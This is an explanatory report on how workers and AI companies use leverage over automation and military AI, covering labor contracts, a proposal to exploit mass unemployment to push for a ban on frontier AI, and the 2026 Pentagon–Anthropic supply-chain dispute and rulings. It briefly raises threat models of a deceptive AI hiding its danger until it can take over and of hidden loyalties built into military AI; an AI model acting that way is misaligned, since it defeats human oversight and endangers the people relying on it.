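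Workers have won firmer limits where employers still needed their labor. In 2025, American video game performers ended a strike of almost a year with a contract that requires companies to get their consent before making a digital copy of their voice or likeness. Performers can suspend that consent during a strike, which stops companies from using the copies to produce new material. Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 and ratified a six-year contract the following February. The contract kept a ban on fully automated equipment and protected jobs where ports introduced other new machines. Both contracts expire, and the dockworkers will have less bargaining power next time if ports elsewhere can take their cargo.

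Staff protests have had less certain results. Microsoft employees campaigned for more than a year against the company's work for the Israeli military, and Microsoft fired several of them. In September 2025, after the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, the company stopped the unit from using some of its cloud and AI services but kept its other work for the military. The newspaper's findings were probably the immediate cause, though the protests had kept attention on the contracts.

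### A labor movement for a ban on advanced AI

A much more ambitious plan would use job losses to stop advanced AI. *Automation and Its Discontents*, by the philosopher Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, argues that rapid automation could unite labor movements across countries behind an enforceable ban on frontier AI research. Sterri and Skjelbred prefer this to an earlier proposal to use AI accidents to build support for a ban, because a small accident can look like a fixable fault, a huge one may come too late, and a deceptive AI might cause none until it is ready to take over. Mass unemployment would be harder to explain away, and employers and small businesses threatened by AI might join the workers.

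The plan requires job losses to come quickly. If people lose their jobs a few at a time, they may blame themselves for not learning new skills, and governments can calm them with small concessions. Sterri therefore suggests that people worried about AI might support faster automation for a while and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

Sterri admits that this is ethically dubious, but argues that society generally allows firms to replace workers with machines. He also accepts that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power or leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. The plan would also require one group to speed up automation while another organized its victims, and it might collapse if the victims found out.

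AI might also become dangerous before it takes many jobs. Sterri replies that investors will keep funding research only if companies can sell useful products along the way, so automation should come first. But a company can profit from one model while keeping a much stronger one for its own use, as Forethought expects the leading developers to do.

Timing is a problem for the workers too. England's Swing rioters acted only after machines had taken their work, and they got nothing from the reform that followed. A movement would have the most leverage when people could see the losses coming but still had their jobs. Sterri thinks the expectation of automation could be enough to mobilize people. If so, making the losses worse seems unnecessary.

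### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company that supplies AI can also refuse to allow some uses of it, and in 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for doing so. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

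On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Judge Rita Lin saw a contradiction in treating Anthropic as both dangerous and essential, and took it as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. But both threats had the same purpose, because Anthropic would lose its ability to refuse whether it was replaced or compelled.

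Anthropic did not give in. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to defense. But both expected the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the Pentagon found a replacement, and Trump threatened criminal consequences if Anthropic was unhelpful.

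In a memo, the Pentagon justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic could not do this because it had no access to a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Anthropic's leverage came from its contract and its ability to withhold newer models. The Pentagon had good reason not to want to need a supplier's permission for military decisions, and Lin agreed that it could choose another vendor. She objected to the much wider punishment, which she found was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

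The government still needed Anthropic's models. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a hurried effort to move classified work to other models. According to a BBC report relayed in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, more than a month behind schedule because several systems relied on it. By then the Pentagon had expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

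Employees of two of those rivals, OpenAI and Google, had taken Anthropic's side. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief they filed in March in their personal capacities. The brief did not stop their employers from working with the Pentagon. Stopping that work would probably have required enough employees to refuse to do it.

The dispute shows how two of Forethought's proposed safeguards can work against each other. Forethought wants AI companies to write limits into their government contracts, and it notes that a government cannot change those terms on its own. It also wants armies to buy from several developers, so that no single company can build a hidden loyalty into all of an army's systems. But having several suppliers makes it easier for a government to drop one that insists on limits. Contract terms would restrain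 a government more reliably if all the leading developers insisted on the same ones, or if the law required them.

The courts have disagreed about whether the punishment was legal, partly because the Pentagon relied on two laws. On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and that the designation broke the first law. Challenges under the second law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which in April refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic were enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

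On September 25 the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that, on the majority's reading, a company can be a supply chain risk without a bad motive. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law targeted deliberate, deceptive subversion and did not cover a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly. CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but its account of the split matches the news reports.

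On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. If the ruling stands, AI companies can still refuse the Pentagon, but those that do may lose far more than the contract in dispute.
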